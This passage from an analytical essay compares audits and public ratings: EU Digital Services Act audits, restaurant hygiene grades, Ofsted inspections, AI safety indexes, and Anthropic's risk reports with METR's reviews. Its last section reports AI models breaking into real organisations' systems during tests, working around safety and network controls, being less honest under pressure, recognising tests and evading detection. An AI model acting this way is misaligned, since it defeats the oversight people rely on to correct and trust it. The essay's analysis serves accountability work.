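or about one in 40. Even at 1% per obligation, a platform would avoid a negative opinion only about 55% of the time. Failures aren't really independent, since a badly run platform is likely to fail in several places, but the overall opinion would still be negative for most platforms.

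Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) argues against this "binary standard". The accounting firm EY audited five Google services on a total of 352 obligations and reached 21 negative conclusions. Google calculates that it complied with 94% of its obligations, but EY gave all five services a negative overall opinion. One of Google Shopping's failures was that its product ratings policy had no concise summary. Google Maps failed a language requirement partly because one set of terms was available in only three official EU languages for most of the year. Google had published those terms in all 24 languages by 28 April 2025, about a month before the audited period ended, but this did not change the conclusion.

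Google is right that the overall opinion doesn't distinguish such lapses from a serious failure to protect users. But Google's 94% figure, like any average, hides individual results, and because it combines five services, it doesn't show how each one did.

Individual conclusions also hide some failures. EY treated an obligation as met if the relevant controls worked for at least 95% of the year and the error rate was no higher than 5%, unless it found another important problem. A control could therefore fail for 18 days of the year without leading to a negative conclusion. On a platform that handles a million complaints, a 5% error rate would mean 50,000 mishandled complaints.

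Accountants use finer distinctions than the law does. They call an opinion "qualified" if a company complied except in certain respects, and "adverse" if the failures are more fundamental. Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts both as negative. Google's *DSA Audit Report* (2024) on YouTube labels a negative conclusion "Partial compliance (negative – except for)". This label is more informative than "negative" alone, but it doesn't show how much harm the exception could do.

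The conclusions on separate obligations are more useful for comparing platforms than the overall opinion, which is the same for nearly every platform. For example, Article 16(5) requires a platform to tell people promptly what it decided about content they reported and how they can challenge the decision. In 2025, 43% of the conclusions on this article were negative, up from 15% a year earlier. Someone who reports a threat could use a platform's conclusion on Article 16(5) to judge whether it is likely to answer.

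### What happened to the finding on X's recommender system

*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) follows X through its first two audits. The consultancy FTI carried out the first in 2024, while the Commission was already investigating whether X had met its systemic risk duties. FTI reached conclusions on those duties anyway, and it was the only auditor in that round to reach any negative ones.

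FTI found basic gaps in X's assessment of how its recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of the data risks but did not produce it. Under its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, X left more borderline posts up but showed them to fewer people. FTI criticised X for counting this policy only as a way to reduce risk, and expected it to also consider whether leaving the posts up created risk.

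In its implementation report, X refused to carry out the recommendations on these duties. It argued that the Commission was still investigating, that the law's meaning was uncertain, and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. X then hired a different auditor, BDO. The second audit report (X, 2025) covers 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. BDO gave no conclusion on any obligation where the Commission was investigating possible breaches.

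FTI's finding disappeared from the current audit, although no one had verified a correction or shown that FTI was wrong. Albert accepts that the Commission might interpret the duties differently and that platforms may change auditors. Other EU audit rules require companies to change auditors periodically to protect the auditors' independence. But a new auditor should have to list every negative conclusion from the previous year and state whether the platform has corrected each problem. The delegated regulation already tells auditors to consider earlier audits when they assess where the risks lie.

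Google's findings show how the process is supposed to work. Of the 21 negative conclusions in 2025, 11 concerned problems that Google had fixed during the audited year, including nine left over from the first audit. EY checked these fixes, so it made no further recommendations. Google says it fixed another seven problems after the audited period ended, which left three unfinished. Its summary describes all 18 as "already remediated", but auditors would not check the last seven until the next audit.

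### Audits compared with the Commission's decisions

BDO gave no conclusion, following guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group advises auditors in many cases not to reach a conclusion on an obligation that the Commission is investigating. For this reason, auditors in the first round reached no conclusion on the main systemic risk duties of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

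The Commission later fined some of the same companies, and others.

| Service | What the Commission did | What auditors concluded |
|---|---|---|
| X | Fined it €120 million in December 2025 for breaching transparency duties. The systemic risk investigation was still open then | FTI reached negative conclusions on systemic risk in 2024. BDO reached none on duties under investigation in 2025 |
| AliExpress | Fined it €550 million over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products | KPMG reached no conclusion on the main systemic risk duties in 2024 |
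| Temu | Fined it €200 million in May 2026 over its risk assessment | Temu had published no audit by December 2025 |

In these cases the auditors left the question to the Commission rather than disagreeing with it. An investigation can take years, and the one into X's systemic risk duties had been open for two years when Albert wrote. If auditors always wait for the result, the obligations that most need an independent check will go without one the longest.

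The auditors justify skipping an obligation by arguing that the Commission may hold important evidence they haven't seen. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, finds no legal basis for this. He notes that a platform can redact sensitive information from the public version of an audit, so secrecy doesn't justify leaving the work out. EY also couldn't blame Facebook for withholding evidence, since it wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully. Albert suspects that auditors mainly fear professional or legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

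Auditors' fear of missing evidence during an investigation is understandable, but they may not have seen all the evidence for any obligation, and the regulation asks for a "high but not absolute" level of assurance. FTI showed that an auditor can reach a conclusion during an investigation. It did so again with the pornography site Pornhub, which refuses to verify ages across its whole site despite calls from EU officials. Pornhub argues that this would endanger adults' privacy and push people towards less safe sites. FTI rejected the argument and in 2026 found the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. However, FTI can only repeat its recommendation.

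A check of procedures could also miss problems like those the Commission alleges in its latest case against Temu. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes preliminary findings that Temu can still contest. An automated system at Temu compares new listings with ones it has already judged non-compliant. An auditor who checked only whether this system existed and ran every day could approve it. The Commission objected that the system did not focus enough on whether the products were unsafe. It also found that Temu punished individual stores rather than the traders behind them, so a trader who lost one store could keep selling through others.

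### Who decides what the law requires

Auditors reasonably complain that the criteria are vague. A platform must reduce systemic risks through "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, but nobody has settled how much reduction is enough. KPMG attributes the many "positive with comments" conclusions on these duties to the duties' broad and subjective wording, and wants further guidance.

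In the first round, auditors mostly dealt with the uncertainty by checking procedures. According to Albert, several recommended clearer internal policies on when a new feature needs a risk assessment, without judging whether any particular feature should have had one. Under its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. EY copied its audit criteria from the text of the law and added Meta's definitions where Meta had any.

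Some of those definitions are generous. The DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Holznagel reports that Facebook's threshold started at seven violations in a year, and the penalty at that point was a 24-hour block.

The delegated regulation encourages this approach. Auditors must base their criteria on information from the platform, including its own benchmarks. According to the European Commission, if a platform meets its benchmark but the auditor has remarks on that benchmark, the conclusion should be "positive with comments". A platform with a lax benchmark can therefore get a favourable conclusion even if the auditor objects to it. Evolv had similar influence over its scanner test when it drafted the criteria.

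Holznagel, by contrast, argues that auditors may use a platform's measurements but must interpret the law for themselves, because Article 37 requires them to assess compliance with the DSA and not with the platform's interpretation of it. He accepts that auditors would sometimes disagree, as lower courts do, and thinks this would help settle what the law means. This seems better than the present arrangement, in which interpretations already differ but readers can't easily see it. For example, the DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight platforms on a duty to let users label commercial posts. Auditors judged all eight compliant, although they seemed to understand the duty differently.

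Good audit results on recommender systems are especially easy to misread. KPMG found no negative conclusions in 2025 on Articles 27 and 38, but these articles only require a platform to explain its recommender system and offer an option that doesn't rely on profiling the user. A platform can do both while its default feed promotes harmful videos. Articles 34 and 35 cover that danger, but auditors often gave no conclusion on them or looked mainly at documents.

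In its first YouTube audit, EY checked the recommender system's code and documentation against the public description of the system's main factors. It stated that it gave no assurance about the design, operation or monitoring of algorithmic systems because algorithms may not work as intended. Holznagel considers that possibility a reason to test them. The regulation requires such tests only where an auditor has reasonable doubts or thinks them necessary.

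Auditors can judge a platform's design if they choose to. In 2025, one gave a platform a negative conclusion on manipulative design because of its infinite scroll and time-limited offers. The Commission has also supplied some of the missing guidance in its July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors, which recommend age verification for high-risk content and reject relying on users to state their own age. Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their child protection measures with these guidelines.

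### Independence and secrecy

Platforms choose and pay their auditors, as Jensen Farms did. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. While the EU was still drafting the law, the Counter Extremism Project (2021) warned that auditors could become less willing to reach negative findings after working with a platform for a long time, and that they might be lenient to protect their consulting contracts. It wanted the law to separate auditing from consulting.

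The final rules address part of this concern. Before hiring an auditor, a platform must check the firm's independence, looking especially closely at other services it provides, including advice on DSA compliance. The audit report must include their contract as an annex, which is how Holznagel could read EY's terms with Meta. But the platform still chooses its auditor, and X could replace a critical one with one whose industry group advised silence. The many negative opinions don't prove that auditors are independent, since even a trivial breach can lead to one.

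Secrecy is a smaller problem here than with Evolv, because the audit reports are public and include a conclusion for each obligation. Researchers complain more that the reports are vague about matters such as the evidence auditors relied on and how they tested it. The related risk assessments have caused a sharper dispute. The EU Ombudsman found maladministration in the Commission's decision to withhold X's first risk assessment, which the Commission had received in September 2023. According to The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman blasts EU executive for withholding key social media risk report* (2026), she said that scrutiny of large platforms could not be treated as solely a private interest.

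The audits will soon cover an AI chatbot. The National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026 and that the additional duties apply from January 2027. Under the delegated regulation's timetable, the first audit report on ChatGPT should be complete by about the end of 2027. The Commission is also evaluating the DSA as a whole. It will accept evidence until 22 January 2027 and aims to finish by November of that year, according to the Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

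## Public grades for restaurants, schools and AI companies

Few diners or parents will read a list of findings, but they may look at a single grade. If enough of them act on it, a business has a reason to improve without an order from a regulator. This is the best argument for overall ratings, and its supporters often cite Los Angeles, where restaurants began displaying hygiene grades in their windows in 1998.

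### Letter grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens on three consecutive evenings. A month later the county government voted to put hygiene grades in restaurant windows. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but restaurants did not have to show customers the scores. Jin and Leslie treated this sudden change as a natural experiment in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003).

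An inspector started at 100 and deducted a fixed number of points for each violation, such as 5 for food at the wrong temperature, 3 for evidence of cockroaches and 2 for a dirty toilet. A score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. The card showed the score instead of a letter if it was below 70. A restaurant with only those three violations scored 90 and displayed an A.

One advantage of fixed deductions over a percentage like the cantaloupe plant's 96% is that nobody can raise the score by adding easy items to the checklist. The county also closed restaurants with severe problems such as infestations, so diners did not depend on the card to warn them of the worst cases.

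Customers paid attention to the cards. Before 1998, a change in a restaurant's score did not affect its revenue. Once the cards were compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and by 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. The average restaurant took in about $260,000 a year, so an A was worth nearly $15,000. Compulsory cards also raised inspection scores by an average of 4.4 points, after allowing for changes in the marking scheme.

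Some of that rise probably came from lenient grading. After the cards appeared, an unusually large number of restaurants scored exactly 90. Jin and Leslie think inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short of an A. To find out whether kitchens had really become cleaner, they turned to hospital records, which didn't depend on the inspections.

### Fewer hospital admissions, but not only in Los Angeles

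Jin and Leslie counted hospital admissions from 1995 to 1999 for illnesses that nearly always come from food. They compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, and food-borne illnesses with other digestive disorders, which cleaner kitchens would not prevent. In 1998 food-borne admissions fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles but rose by 3.2% in the rest of the state. Other digestive admissions in Los Angeles rose by 2.9%. Using their full statistical model, they attributed a fall of about 20% in food-borne admissions to the grades.

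Nearly 30 places, from New York to South Korea, have since adopted restaurant grades, according to *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019). Officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61% of the debates that the three researchers identified.

But Los Angeles had only 309 to 431 of these admissions a year, so the fall in 1998 amounted to fewer than 60 people. A single outbreak could change the total by more than that.

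Ho and colleagues extended the hospital records to 1983–2009 and collected official reports of salmonella cases back to 1964. They found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck Southern California shortly before Jin and Leslie's data begin. The main cause appears to have been contaminated eggs from one large ranch. Egg producers introduced testing and vaccination, and infections then fell for years across Southern California. There was no such fall in Northern California because the outbreak had not occurred there. Because Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the whole state, they mistook the end of the outbreak for an effect of the cards.

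In 1998, the salmonella rate fell more in Orange County, which has not graded restaurants in modern times, than in Los Angeles. Orange County's rate fell 41%, from 20.3 to 12.0 cases per 100,000 people, while Los Angeles's fell 20%, from 20.0 to 16.1.

Ho and colleagues also ran a placebo test. They applied the original model to the other Southern Californian counties as if those had introduced grades in 1998, although none had changed its policy. The estimated effect was still as large as in Los Angeles.

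The model had a second fault. It allowed food-borne and other digestive admissions to follow separate trends in Los Angeles, but assumed that they shared one trend everywhere else. In the rest of Southern California, food-borne admissions had fallen by 0.19 on the logarithmic scale that the researchers used (about 17%), while other digestive admissions had risen by 0.09. The shared trend is the average of the two,

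(−0.19 + 0.09) ÷ 2 = −0.05,

which is wrong for both. Measured against that average, the grades seem to have cut food-borne admissions by 0.28, or about 24%. With separate trends, the estimated effect is 0.02, which is practically nothing.

Jin and Leslie (2019) replied in the same issue, confirming that the fall in Los Angeles was pronounced compared with central and Northern California but insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too.

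That is hard to believe of an effect this large and quick. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, point out that Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles, and that the same effect appears in the model across the region within the first quarter of 1998. Even in Los Angeles, by Jin and Leslie's own figures, restaurants had no grade card for about 85% of that quarter, because most were still waiting for an inspection. According to Handan-Nader and Ho, Jin and Leslie also accepted that results with separate trends are more trustworthy.

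The evidence no longer supports the claim that the cards reduced illness, but these data can't show whether they did. With the rest of Southern California as the comparison, the estimated effect of compulsory cards is zero, but the margin of error includes a fall in illness of about 18%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader acknowledge that the better designs lack the statistical power to detect even substantial effects. They did not re-examine the effects on revenue and inspection scores.

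### Inflated grades and specific warnings

Grades have been unreliable in other cities. Ho's earlier article *Fudging the Nudge* drew on more than 700,000 inspections in ten places. According to the Transparency Policy Project's summary, it found that grades became inflated in San Diego and that inspectors' scores in New York were significantly inconsistent. A New York restaurant's grade may therefore depend as much on the inspector as on the kitchen.

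*Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the City of San Francisco, tested hygiene scores and then an alert that was closer to publishing a finding. Showing the scores on Yelp reduced purchase intentions by 12% at restaurants with low scores, relative to those with higher ones. Purchase intentions fell by a further 9% when the study added the alert, which appeared only for restaurants with poor conditions and high-risk violations. Restaurants that received an alert were also less likely to receive a second.

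An alert about a high-risk violation is useful because it is rare and singles out a serious problem. When most restaurants have an A, the grade gives customers little help in choosing between them. An alert can also be short enough to read on a phone, so publishing serious findings doesn't require publishing the whole inspection report.

### One judgement for a whole school

A public grade can also harm the people who receive it. In November 2022, Ofsted, England's school inspectorate, visited Caversham Primary School in Reading. Ofsted had not inspected the school for 13 years because an earlier policy exempted schools with the top rating, "outstanding", from routine visits. It downgraded the school from its highest rating to its lowest over safeguarding (protecting children from harm), according to ITV News' *Ofsted urged by coroner to act after suicide of Reading headteacher* (2023).

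Head teacher Ruth Perry took her own life in January 2023 while waiting for Ofsted to publish its inspection report. That December, the coroner, Heidi Connor, recorded a conclusion of "Suicide, contributed to by an Ofsted inspection carried out in November 2022" (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Ruth Perry Prevention of future deaths report*, 2023). She found that the inspection "lacked fairness, respect and sensitivity" and that Perry's mental health deteriorated significantly during it (Local Government Lawyer, *Independent review makes recommendations for improvement at council following death of headteacher*).

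Connor (2023) sent a formal warning about the risk of further deaths to Ofsted, the Department for Education and Reading Borough Council. Tes' *Ruth Perry* reports that Connor raised concerns about the impact of Ofsted's grades and its failure to hold a "learning review" after Perry's death. In the inspectorate's response (Ofsted, 2023), its new chief inspector apologised for the part the inspection had played.

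Connor criticised the conduct of the inspection as well as the effect of the grades, so a different rating system would not have addressed all her concerns. But the case does show the harm a single judgement can do. A small school's grade is in practice also a public grade for its head teacher, who can't share the blame the way the managers of a large company can.

The rating worked like an automatic-fail rule, since concerns about one area put the school at the bottom of the scale. Such a rule makes sense because excellent teaching does not protect a child whom the school has failed to keep safe. But "inadequate" described the whole school, so a parent could not tell from it whether the teaching was good or bad.

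The label can also last longer than the problem. According to School Vacancies' *Coroner concludes Ofsted inspection contributed to Ruth Perry's death* (2023), Ofsted later rated Caversham "good". The school had therefore held three different ratings in little more than a year. Either it had corrected its problems quickly or the first inspectors had been too harsh, and the grades can't show which. Los Angeles County let each restaurant pay $161 for an extra inspection once a year, because an owner might correct a violation in days but display a low grade for months.

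An independent review for Reading Borough Council recommended that the council support calls for Ofsted to scrap its one-word judgements. Without these judgements, a safeguarding failure can still have automatic consequences. An inspectorate can require the school to correct the failure at once, and inspectors can return to check. They can report separately on how good the teaching is.

### A C+ for AI safety

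The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. Seven experts in AI and its governance reviewed evidence from public material and a survey that five of the companies answered. The experts did not have the access an auditor inside a company would have.

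Each reviewer gave every company a letter grade for each domain and could decide how much weight to give each indicator. FLI then averaged the reviewers' assessments. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, with a score of 2.66. The points in the table use FLI's scale, on which an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

| Domain | Indicators | Anthropic's grade | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
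| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | 2.3 |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | 2.7 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | 2.7 |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | 1.3 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | 3.0 |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | 3.3 |

The plain average of the six domains is

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 2.55,

a little below the published 2.66. Rounding can explain the gap. FLI seems to round down, since 2.66 became a C+ although it is much closer to 2.7, the value of a B-. If FLI also rounded the domain grades down, the exact domain scores could average anything from 2.55 to about 2.9. So the published score is consistent with giving all six domains equal weight.

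Anthropic's overall grade of C+ doesn't show that it received a D+ for existential safety. This domain covers a company's strategy for preventing the largest-scale AI catastrophes, its internal monitoring and control of its systems, and its support for safety research. If Anthropic had received an F there, its overall score would have fallen to about 2.4, which is still a C+. Meta received an F for existential safety but a D+ overall. If each company's overall grade were its lowest domain grade, Anthropic and OpenAI would have a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F.

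Sharing information partly makes up for poor control measures, because it helps outsiders notice them. But it doesn't control an AI system, and FLI reports that the reviewers judged even the constructive attempts at existential safety "entirely inadequate".

The index is much harder to misread than the cantaloupe plant's "superior" rating. The reviewers graded against absolute standards, so even the best company got only a C+, and nobody is likely to think that means the company is safe. The domain grades appear directly below the overall grade. For a journalist or legislator with five minutes, the index is a decent summary of nine companies.

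FLI's ratings of AI companies would be more useful if they showed each reviewer's grades. FLI publishes the evidence but keeps those grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether all seven reviewers gave Anthropic a D+ for existential safety or some gave it a B and others an F. Some of the indicators are also easy to satisfy. For example, one of the ten for information sharing is whether the company answered FLI's own survey, which does give the public information but takes much less work than learning to control an advanced AI system.

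### 780 scores with reasons

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, took a narrower subject and published far more of their reasoning. They examined the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies, which describe how each company will identify and manage catastrophic risks. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, drawn partly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, they quote the framework, explain their reasoning and suggest improvements.

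This study also gives each company an overall percentage. Anthropic had the highest, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%, with a median of 18%. But readers can look up every criterion behind a company's score and check the supporting quotation. A company that thinks its score is unfair can point to a passage the researchers missed.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score an imaginary company would get if it matched the highest score among the 12 companies on each criterion. Suppose one company scores 80% on setting risk limits and 10% on audits, and another scores the reverse. Both average 45%, but a company that matched the higher score on each criterion would average 80%.

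| Part of the framework | Peer ceiling | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% |

A company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 54% overall, three times the median. This is a useful answer to a company that calls the criteria unrealistic, since a competitor has already made each of the commitments that count towards the 54%. But copying competitors won't be enough in every area, because all 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

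Scores on individual criteria are much more helpful to an engineer or a policy team than a letter grade. Seven of the 12 companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors, and each can see from that score what its framework lacks. Companies can't identify such gaps from a C+ for safety alone, although FLI adds recommendations for each company.

The two evaluations also show how much a grade depends on the standard used. FLI gave Anthropic a B- for its safety framework, the best grade in that domain, while Stelling and colleagues gave it 34%. Anthropic revised its framework between the two evaluations, but the results probably differ mainly because Stelling and colleagues compared new AI policies with practices that older industries have developed over decades.

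Stelling and colleagues gave detailed reasons for their scores, but they checked only whether a commitment appeared in a framework, not how good it was or whether the company kept it. A company could therefore raise its score by adding commitments to its framework, even if it didn't keep them. FLI's index covers more of what companies do, including test results, safety incidents and military work.

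### Who responds to a grade

The best evidence that grades change behaviour concerns restaurant customers and the owners who compete for them. Diners can easily go to another restaurant. Patients and parents have fewer choices, and grades appear to affect them less. Ho and colleagues cite research in which report cards led patients to choose better nursing homes, but only to a "minimal" extent. Another study found that school grades affected house prices at first, but the effect faded because the grades fluctuated so much.

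People who receive grades may also respond in ways that help nobody. In a study of report cards for heart surgery, the cards left patients worse off overall because of how hospitals chose whom to treat. A hospital can improve its record by turning away the sickest patients, just as an inspector can give a restaurant an A by ignoring one violation.

Stelling and colleagues argue that public scores can influence AI companies through their reputations, especially when reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators. This is plausible, but the record of FLI's index is mixed. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, Meta's overall grade rose from D to D+, while those of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell. Anthropic's stayed at C+, although FLI criticises the company for weakening its commitment to pause development. FLI also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military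 use, which may explain some of the changes.

Even if companies clearly improved, it would be hard to credit the index. FLI notes that several companies published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU. Those deadlines could mislead a researcher as the salmonella outbreak misled Jin and Leslie. A fairer test would compare companies in the index with similar ones outside it, such as Cohere, G42 and Microsoft, which have published frameworks that FLI does not grade. Scoring all the frameworks again on the same 65 criteria would show whether the graded companies had improved faster. With so few companies, only a large difference would be convincing.

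Regulators may turn out to be the most important readers, and they need the details. California's SB-53 requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own. To impose a fine, the state would have to identify a specific commitment and show that the company had broken it. Stelling and colleagues warn that vague wording such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" makes this difficult.

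## Risk verdicts and outside reviews at frontier AI developers

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish their own safety verdicts. On 24 July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rated the risk of serious harm from misaligned behaviour "very low". A model is misaligned if it acts against the intentions of the people who build or use it. By 1 September Anthropic had raised the rating to "low". Between those dates, it disclosed that several of its models had broken into the computer systems of real organisations during tests.

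### System cards and risk reports

Anthropic publishes a system card with every new model, describing what the model can do, how it behaved in tests and which safeguards it has. Less often, it publishes a risk report, which covers all its models and discusses its protective measures in more depth. The company assesses four dangers: misaligned models, AI that automates research and development fast enough to threaten international security, help with making known chemical or biological weapons, and help with developing new ones. Each danger gets its own verdict, so a good result on weapons can't make up for a bad one on misalignment.

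Anthropic writes both documents and runs most of the tests itself, so neither is an audit. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, has come closest to being an auditor. METR (2025) reviewed a pilot version of Anthropic's risk report in October 2025, and it reviewed two more of the company's reports in 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside their own companies.

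### How sixteen answers became "very low"

One part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, dealt with automated R&D. Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe of this kind from Claude Opus 4.6, or from any less capable Claude model, was very low. Its argument went roughly as follows:

1. AI research is the field Anthropic understands best, so it can serve as an early indicator for other fields.
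2. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so they could no longer show that it fell short.
3. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.
4. According to Anthropic, none of the 16 thought that it could.
5. A model that can't replace an entry-level researcher can't automate R&D, so the risk is very low.

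METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) challenges several of these steps. The most reassuring answer on the survey was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would both have had to choose that answer, so even 16 such answers could not establish that the chance was very low.

Five of the 16 employees had not chosen that answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and wrote that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never answered the question directly, so the follow-up raised the count from 11 to 15, but Anthropic described it as if it were 16. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. METR saw summaries of these conversations and had no reason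 to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

METR also objected to the last step of the argument, because AI could speed up AI progress enough to cause the dangers Anthropic was worried about without fully automating research. For example, AI could do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of research.

METR assessed the main claims separately.

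| Anthropic's claim | METR on the reasoning | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 can't fully automate R&D in key fields and isn't very close to it | Significant issues | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated R&D is very low | Significant issues | Yes |
| The same would hold if every AI developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Yes |
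| If Anthropic becomes less sure of the model's limits, its risk reports must become more comprehensive | Sufficient | Yes |

METR agreed with Anthropic's verdict of "very low" risk but not with how Anthropic reached it. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate R&D, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model doing so. If METR had seen only the evidence in the risk report, it would probably have disagreed with the verdict. Someone who reads only that METR agreed will miss the more worrying finding that Anthropic's method might not have detected a high risk.

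METR calls an issue "critical" only if it is likely to change the report's main conclusion, and it found no critical issues. British electrical inspectors, by contrast, grade a defect by the danger it poses. METR adds that without its outside evidence, it would have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have rated some of the same issues critical if the answers had not reassured it.

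METR wrote two versions of this review and listed the miscounted survey answer as a significant issue only in the original. It omitted the issue from the update because it expected Anthropic to correct the sentence, which amounts to closing a finding before verifying the fix. However, METR (2026) published both versions, recommended the original to readers, and promised a further review if Anthropic's changes materially affected its opinion. Buyers of Evolv's scanner, by contrast, had public access only to the version that the manufacturer had helped edit.

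Anthropic could have blocked publication of METR's review, but it allowed publication and made no redactions. It had also allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if none had appeared. METR wants future agreements to let a developer redact sensitive passages but not block publication.

### Agreement with a doubt inside it

METR had reached a similar conclusion in March about a separate report, in which Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". That report considered eight ways sabotage by a model could lead to a catastrophe, such as planting hidden weaknesses in code or distorting decisions in a government. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic on five of the eight and mostly agreed on the other three.

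But METR was uncertain about one of the four general claims behind the verdict, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, and METR wanted Anthropic to investigate this possibility more deeply. METR also noted that the tests had missed some minor misaligned behaviour, and suspected there was more.

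METR still accepted the overall verdict, partly because Anthropic had other arguments, including that the model had limited ability to carry out long plans under monitoring. METR (2026) said it would have been less confident without the weeks of public use that had passed with no major incident. This evidence has the same weakness as the Nimrod's 30 years of flying, and it covers a much shorter period.

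### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026) based its misalignment verdict largely on a comparison with earlier models. Anthropic had already rated the risk from Claude Fable 5 as very low. Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new worrying tendencies, so it received the same rating. The Fable 5 rating had itself updated an assessment of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Comparing similar models saves work, but any mistake in the first assessment carries over to the later ones.

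Anthropic published the next card, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, on 1 September. The two names refer to the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for the public, while Mythos has looser restrictions and is for vetted users. Anthropic reported many individual findings along with both verdicts.

| Subject | Opus 5, July | Mythos 5.1, September |
|---|---|---|
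| Risk from misalignment | Very low | Low |
| Automated test of behaviour | Anthropic's best result so far | Slightly worse than Opus 5, better than Mythos 5 |
| Use inside Anthropic | Some attempts to get round safety or network restrictions, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses | Some attempts to work around safety controls, also in fewer than 0.01% |
| Honesty | Sometimes gave confident answers when it was unsure | Less honest under pressure than other recent models |
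| Difficulty of checking | More awareness of being tested than Anthropic would like, though less than in some recent models | Better at avoiding detection in tests, which may make it harder to monitor |

Anthropic thinks these findings are compatible with a low risk of catastrophe because, in the cases it observed, the models were trying to complete a user's task and showed no sign of pursuing goals of their own. That distinction is reasonable, but "very low" referred only to catastrophic or similarly serious harm. A customer who reads only the verdict could easily think Anthropic meant that Opus 5 would never try to enter a computer system without permission, which it did not.

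The September card also contains a result that resembles the FI code in British electrical reports. On a test of running an influence campaign, a version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher tier of harmful manipulation. The company classified the result as "inconclusive" because the test used simulated people and had become so easy that it no longer distinguished between capable models. Given these limitations, the result is not a good basis for concluding either that the model is dangerous or that it is safe.

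Anthropic had already raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" in its August risk report, citing increased uncertainty after the break-ins. The change did not result from anything the company found in Mythos 5.1. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support" the "very low" rating.

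That headline refers to another disclosure in the August report, that Anthropic had not applied its biological weapons filters to exchanges with contractors for eleven months. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog, notes that the company had not noticed this earlier and that it retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons. The new rating was no higher than "low". In the July card, Anthropic had listed real-time filters among the measures that kept this risk down. Even a careful list of findings leaves out problems that nobody has noticed.

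### What METR tested in September

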